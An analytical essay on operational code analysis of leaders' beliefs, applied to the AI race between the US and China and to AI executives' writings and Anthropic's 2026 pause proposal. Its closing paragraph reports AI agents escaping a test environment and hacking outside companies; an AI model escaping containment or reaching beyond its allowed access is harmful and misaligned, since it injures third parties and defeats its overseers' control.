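Speeches may not reveal a leader's own beliefs, because leaders rarely write them and they adapt what they say to the audience. Feng and He accept that Xi's statements may express what the Chinese leadership agreed on rather than his personal beliefs. This may not matter much for predicting policy, since a text the leadership has approved is a reasonable guide to what it intends. PsyCL's *FAQ* distinguishes prepared from spontaneous speech, but Özdamar, Halistoprak and Young point out that leaders rehearse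 most interviews too, so answers that seem unscripted may not be better evidence of what a leader believes.

A leader might also be lying in public. Saddam Hussein provides unusually good evidence on this because he recorded thousands of his meetings and telephone calls, and American forces found the recordings after the 2003 invasion. Researchers ran Profiler Plus on 58,000 words of his private talk and 330,000 words of his public speeches and interviews, and he scored as similarly hostile in both. His P-1 was 0.11 in private and 0.14 in public, against an average of 0.34 for 110 political leaders. His I-1 was 0.26 in private and 0.35 in public, against an average of 0.54.

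The public and private scores disagreed about the United States. In public, Saddam described America as hostile (−0.06) and Iraq as fairly cooperative (0.37). In private, he described America as the more cooperative of the two (0.19) and Iraq as hostile (−0.14). An analyst who inferred his strategy towards Washington from his speeches would have got the sign wrong. The private sample on America was only about 7,000 words, and he may have been posturing for his ministers. Still, the comparison suggests that public speech is a fair guide to a leader's general outlook but a much worse guide to his intentions towards a particular rival.

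Campaign speeches may not show what candidates believe, because candidates say what wins votes. Özdamar, Halistoprak and Young scored ten of Trump's foreign policy speeches from the 2016 campaign. His P-1 of 0.14 was more than three standard deviations below the average president's, and his I-1 of 0.30 was more than two below. In the passages on the Middle East alone, his P-1 was −0.01. They argued that his profile, which also drew on leadership trait analysis, showed he was reluctant to get involved where the United States had no immediate interest, and that his decision to pull troops out of Syria should therefore not have been a surprise.

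The scores alone do not support that forecast. A leader who sees the Middle East as hostile and is readier than other presidents to use conflict might just as well escalate, and Trump did order missile strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. Trump's statements that the Iraq war was a mistake and that protecting other countries cost too much are better evidence of reluctance, and Leites would have found them by reading, without scores. The researchers also published their forecast after the event, and one of them, Young, co-authored VICS and developed Profiler Plus.

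The choice of speeches also affects the scores. Walker and colleagues had scored candidate Trump from another sample and got a P-1 of 0.26 and an I-1 of 0.19. Trump described others as more cooperative than his own side in that sample, but described his own side as more cooperative in the 2023 study. Özdamar and his co-authors call the differences slight because both sets of scores put Trump in the same type. But the gap in P-1 is more than 1.5 times the standard deviation among presidents.

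Small samples make this worse. PsyCL treats any score from fewer than 4,000 words as unreliable, and the company behind Profiler Plus recommends 10,000. Even with more text, scores can change without a change in beliefs. Researchers have compared Trump's scores from before his presidency, from his first three years in office and from the nine months after COVID-19 broke out. The pandemic certainly changed what he had to talk about and may also have changed his beliefs, so a change in his scores could reflect either.

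### Software as the coder

Early users of VICS coded speeches by hand. Profiler Plus made it practical to score hundreds of speeches, and it gives the same text the same score every time, which partly answers Yee's complaint that two scholars could read a speech differently. People outside universities have used it too. Young (2023) lists a series of US government contracts, beginning in 1998, for assessing foreign leaders.

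Scores from software and from human coders are not interchangeable. Kesgin shows this for leadership trait analysis, where the average need for power was 0.50 among 87 heads of state scored by hand and 0.26 among 214 leaders scored by Profiler Plus. The samples differ, but a gap that large probably comes mostly from the difference in coding method. A researcher therefore has to score a leader by the same method used for the comparison group.

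The software also takes every sentence literally. Luengas quotes a speech from January 2016 in which Trump complained that America defended rich countries for almost nothing. Each time he said "We protect" and named a country, the program recorded a reward by the self. It counted "They pay us peanuts" as a reward by others. So a passage about allies cheating America raised both his I-1 and his P-1. Luengas suspected that the program would misread populists in this way more than other politicians, because populists use simple words and leave a lot implied.

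To test this, Luengas scored Trump, Boris Johnson and Narendra Modi before and after each came to power. Trump and Johnson scored as much more cooperative than Luengas expected, although their scores moved in the expected direction once they took office. Modi's overall scores fit Luengas's expectations, but the change in them did not. The miscoded passage is strong evidence of a fault in the program. The overall scores are weaker evidence, because they show an error only if Luengas's expectations were right, which is what measuring beliefs is meant to check.

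Language models could deal with the literalism, since they can process a whole passage and recognise that Trump is complaining. But a model trained on a great deal of text about Trump might code an ambiguous sentence as a threat because of his reputation, so the score would partly reflect what people already think of him. Removing names from the text would help, although a model may still recognise a famous speech. Researchers would also have to rescore the comparison group with the same model and check a sample of its decisions against those of several human coders.

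## Applying the method to governments and companies competing in AI

No researcher seems to have published or proposed an operational code analysis of an AI company's leader. Researchers have scored official documents from the United States and China, but those documents dealt with intelligence and defence, not AI. These studies still show how an analyst can treat a whole government as the holder of beliefs.

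### Scoring a group

An official document usually has many authors, so the analyst looks for a type of text that the whole group has to approve. The analyst must also give the software a list of names to count as "self", such as the names of the group's agencies, and then scores the verbs as if one person had written the text.

Mastro (2008), in *Cognitions of the Community*, applied operational code analysis to the US intelligence agencies. Mastro used National Intelligence Estimates, which give the agencies' joint judgements on security issues, rather than speeches by the Director of Central Intelligence, because the director had real authority only over the CIA. Mastro selected 30 of the 59 suitable declassified estimates written between 1950 and 2007, five from each of six periods divided by events such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

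The agencies' average P-1 was 0.16, so they described other actors as slightly more cooperative than hostile, and their P-4 was only 0.10. Mastro tested six hypotheses and found strong support for two: that the agencies think they have little control over events, and that their outlook stays the same over time. The evidence for both is weaker than it looks. The P-4 is low because the estimates contain 170 verbs about the agencies and 1,562 about other actors, whom intelligence estimates are meant to describe. The agencies' outlook may also have changed, since P-1 was 0.31 during détente and −0.01 after the 2001 attacks. The statistical tests found no significant difference, but with five estimates per period they could easily have missed a real one.

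Yang, Keller and Molnar (2018), in *An Operational Code Analysis of China's National Defense White Papers*, compared three generations of Chinese leaders using the white papers of 1998 to 2015. They found that under Xi Jinping the white papers presented the political world as less friendly and cooperative strategies as less attractive, but both threats and promises as more useful than under his predecessors. This suggests a leadership still willing to bargain, but readier to bargain hard. However, only two of the white papers, those of 2013 and 2015, were published while Xi led the party, and the second was about military strategy, a subject that tends to involve talk of threats.

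Analysts could learn little about any one member of a group from even an accurate group code. The historian Joseph Torigian has warned that people who share a Bolshevik code still differ from one another. In the Wilson Center's *Xi Jinping and Ideology*, he uses the life of Xi's father, the revolutionary Xi Zhongxun, to show how hard it is to place Chinese leaders on an ideological spectrum. Xi Jinping dislikes dogmatism but is preoccupied with conviction and dedication, a mixture that outsiders may find contradictory. Torigian also thinks it is very difficult to link ideology to particular actions, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer Xi's AI policy from his Leninist schooling.

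### Does Beijing believe it is in a race to AGI?

A common assumption in American policy debate is that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ, and OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first. In July 2026, American labs and policymakers still feared that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

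There is some evidence for the assumption. In 2017 China's government set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Chinese Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, and the chief executive of Alibaba have both said that AGI is their company's goal. Torigian's account of Xi also fits a race, because it says Xi believes that the United States opposes Beijing over both ideology and power and that its efforts to undermine the party will only increase.

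But the Politburo's phrase can equally mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover an ordinary chatbot. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for using AI throughout the economy, including 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Chinese companies have also released many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the rest would have good reason to stop these releases.

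None of this is conclusive. A government could publish plans about factories while running a secret AGI programme, and companies with weaker chips may give models away just to win users. The evidence shows that China wants to lead in AI and that some of its companies want AGI, but there is much weaker evidence that its leaders expect the first country to reach AGI to win permanently. Even if Xi sees the United States as hostile, that doesn't show he expects this, since he could respond by racing to AGI, by making China's own chips or by automating its industry.

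American analysts may also be reading their own theory into Chinese statements, as historians accused Cold War behavioural scientists of doing with the Soviets. This mistake could be harmful, because if Washington speeds up in the belief that Beijing is racing, Beijing will have more reason to race.

### Two studies of what AI executives write

The closest work on company leaders comes from discourse analysis, which studies how texts present the world and whose authority they support.

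In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) looked for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Of 19 executives and investors with power over AI, seven had written enough to be included, and the study used two texts from each, published between 2017 and 2025. It excluded Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, because they had published no suitable texts. Pérez-Urbina coded sentences that supported or opposed the doctrine, weighted the codes and adjusted for length. A text's adherence score is its "pro" total minus its "anti" total, and its balance score is the smaller total divided by the sum of both. A text with 10 points for and 5 against would score 5 for adherence and 0.33 for balance.

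The executives' outlooks differed. The investor Marc Andreessen's texts were extremely one-sided in favour of technology, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called for legal and political controls as well as technical ones. Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of a near-utopian future with the claim that technology drives progress. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, scored very differently in his two texts. His 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were the most strongly "anti" in the collection, while his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI was optimistic with reservations. The texts' different subjects are enough to explain most of the gap, though Amodei may also have changed his mind.

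In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) closely read that 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, alongside *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman's essay, published in September 2024, is about a thousand words long, and Amodei's, published that October, is about ten times as long. Barkett found the same four moves in both. Each man prophesies while avoiding the label of prophet, treats powerful AI as the next stage of history, admits risks without letting them change his forecast, and makes companies like his own seem indispensable without discussing their commercial interests.

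Barkett argues that two competitors with different cultures would have written less similar essays if the rhetoric reflected only personality, so the competitors' position in the industry must be part of the explanation. That is plausible, but Barkett deliberately chose two essays of the same kind and did not compare them with any by outsiders. Optimistic essays about technology may follow this pattern whoever writes them.

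Neither study produced an operational code. Pérez-Urbina measured attitudes to technology and warned against treating the scores as measures of anyone's beliefs. Barkett treated the essays as public performances, which can create authority whether or not the writer is sincere. Both studies largely omit George's questions about opponents, risk, timing and the choice of means.

### An illustration with Altman and Amodei

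The same two essays can illustrate how to apply three of George's questions, but they are far too little evidence for a profile of either man.

*What are one's opponents like?* Altman's essay, written for the general public, names no opponent, although two months earlier, in July 2024, he had argued in the *Washington Post* that either the United States and its allies or authoritarian governments would shape AI. In Amodei's essay, the opponents are authoritarian states. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in AI, deny its adversaries advanced chips, and then offer them a share of the benefits if they stop competing. He calls the result he hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting victory for liberal democracy. The Bolsheviks also expected final victory, but unlike Amodei, they did not think the enemy could be bought off.

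*How far can leaders shape history?* Altman describes a path to the new age "paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett reads this as a claim that AGI is inevitable. It could also mean that the direction is set and people decide the pace, which would be close to the Bolshevik answer. Amodei is more cautious about the direction, calling the spread of democratic values a "statistical tendency" that AI could speed up.

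*How should one handle risk?* Altman concedes that "it will not be an entirely positive story" and moves straight to the "tremendous" upside. Amodei lists five things that could slow progress, such as the time experiments take and the shortage of data, but none of these is a danger. His fuller answer is in the 2023 version of Anthropic's safety policy, under which the company would keep building stronger models but stop if its safeguards fell behind. This resembles the Bolshevik approach to risk and has the same weakness, which is that it only works if the company notices the danger in time and can still stop.

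Software would have trouble with these essays. Barkett notes that both writers use "we" sometimes for humanity and sometimes for their companies, without marking the change. Profiler Plus treats "we" as the speaker's own side, so it could credit Altman's side with things humanity did over thousands of years.

### Which opponent, and how long a lead?

Stalin saw the capitalist world as the opponent, while the head of an AI company may see it as China, a rival company or the AI itself. Amodei's essay doesn't mention competitors, but according to a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by To Vima, he has told colleagues that OpenAI and other rivals are like tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. Anthropic has also warned that people could lose control of AI systems.

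These images of the opponent call for different conduct. Someone worried mainly about China has a reason to go faster, while someone worried mainly about losing control of AI has a reason to slow down. Averaging all three images into one P-1 score will hide the most important conflict, so an analyst would have to ask George's first question separately about each opponent.

AI systems also make it harder to separate self from other. Suppose an executive's speeches contain 50 usable verbs for what the company does, 20 for what its AI does and 30 for what everyone else does. P-4 is 0.70 if the analyst counts the AI as part of the company and 0.50 if the analyst counts it as other. With the second method, the more a company talked about its AI doing the work, the less in control it would seem, which may not be what the executive believes.

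A more serious gap is that none of George's ten questions covers whether a lead lasts or whether rivals can copy it. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming strategic superiority. Two leaders could answer all ten questions the same way and still disagree about this doctrine. The one who accepts it will see second place as ruin, while the other may expect rivals to catch up within months and care more about putting AI to good use.

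*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. In the second case, being first would bring much less security. An operational code for AI would need at least one extra question, about how much an early lead is worth and how long it will last.

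### Writing for investors, acting under pressure

Executives' essays reach investors, regulators and possible recruits as well as the public. A forecast of enormous benefits supports a company's valuation, and an admission of risk may reassure officials. Barkett accepts that the essays serve these purposes but thinks this explanation is incomplete, because they also help establish the writer as a recognised steward of the technology, with the interests that come with that role. This may be right about how the essays build authority, but it doesn't help an analyst who needs to know what Altman or Amodei believes.

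Texts from before either man ran an AI company answer the objection better, as Kissinger's academic writings did for Walker. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei co-wrote a paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, while working at Google, before Anthropic existed. These texts make it unlikely that either man invented the danger to sell a product. They are much weaker evidence of how each now sees China or the other's company, and Saddam Hussein's recordings suggest that public speech is least reliable about particular rivals.

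The other objection is that beliefs hardly matter, because competition makes every company behave alike. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 petition for an international framework that could slow development. They said that no lab could realistically slow down alone. Pérez-Urbina's results also fit this objection. Altman's essay was strongly in favour of technology and Amodei's 2023 remarks were strongly cautious, yet both their companies kept building more powerful models.

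Competition explains a lot of what the companies have in common. Selection also contributes, since someone who thought nobody should build AGI would be unlikely to run a company that builds it. But leaders still choose which models to hold back, whether to publish the weights and what rules to ask for. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all wanted a body to set standards for the most dangerous models, but disagreed about whether the government alone should have the final say. Competitive pressure also depends partly on what a company believes. A company that expects its rivals to catch up quickly whatever it does has less to lose by waiting a few months.

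### Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company. They reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May. They warned that AI might eventually design its own successors, and said the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development.

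Favaro and Clark wrote that a pause would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop on the same terms, with each able to check that the others had stopped. An agreement would also need to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. They pointed out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. They rejected a pause by one lab alone, arguing that it would mainly change who was in front. They expected Anthropic to pause if a verification system existed and the other leading developers verifiably paused.

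Axios called the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, the game that Walker saw in Kissinger's beliefs. *T* is carrying on while the others pause, *R* is a joint pause, and the dilemma requires *T* > *R*. Anthropic says it would join a verified pause, so by its stated position it ranks *R* above *T*. But Favaro and Clark assume that others may prefer *T*, because whoever continues in secret "could inherit the lead".

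The difference affects what verification can achieve. If every lab ranks *R* above *T*, which game theorists call an assurance game, each is willing to stop once it is sure the others will too, and reliable inspections would be enough. If some labs prefer *T*, inspections work only if the other labs can punish a cheat, for instance by starting again before the cheat gets far ahead. The proposal therefore depends on Anthropic's image of its opponents as well as its view of AI.

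The fear behind the call was not new. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), a hostile commentary, described it as the same concern that had prompted earlier calls. A month before, Clark had already put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The clearer change is in the choice of means. In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to get ahead and bring their adversaries to terms, whereas the 2026 proposal needs labs in several countries to accept the same limits at the same time. These strategies are compatible, because a leader may bargain from strength, but the second gives the opponent a much larger part in making AI safe.

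Anthropic also had tactical reasons to make the call. Fortune (2026) noted that the call came as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed to reports that it had filed confidentially for the sale only days earlier. An offer to stop if everyone else stops commits a company to nothing until the others agree, and Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) warned that US antitrust law might prevent such an agreement. When Anthropic later backed "coordinated pacing", Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* observed that calls like this let companies look like champions of safety without doing much.

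The timing of the warning is weaker evidence of tactics than it seems, because a company about to sell shares also has a reason not to tell investors that it might halt its main work. And a tactic can serve a sincere belief. Clark told Axios that Anthropic wanted to "socialize the concept" and prepare lawmakers (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026), which is what someone who believed the warning would do.

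Actions that cost money are better evidence of beliefs than essays or motives. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and he began to speak publicly of a need to pace development. A pause in training costs money, so it suggests real alarm. But in early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model. Altman may have decided that the problem was under control, or he may have been just as worried but unwilling to fall behind. His public statements fit both explanations, and only records of OpenAI's internal deliberations could show which is right.
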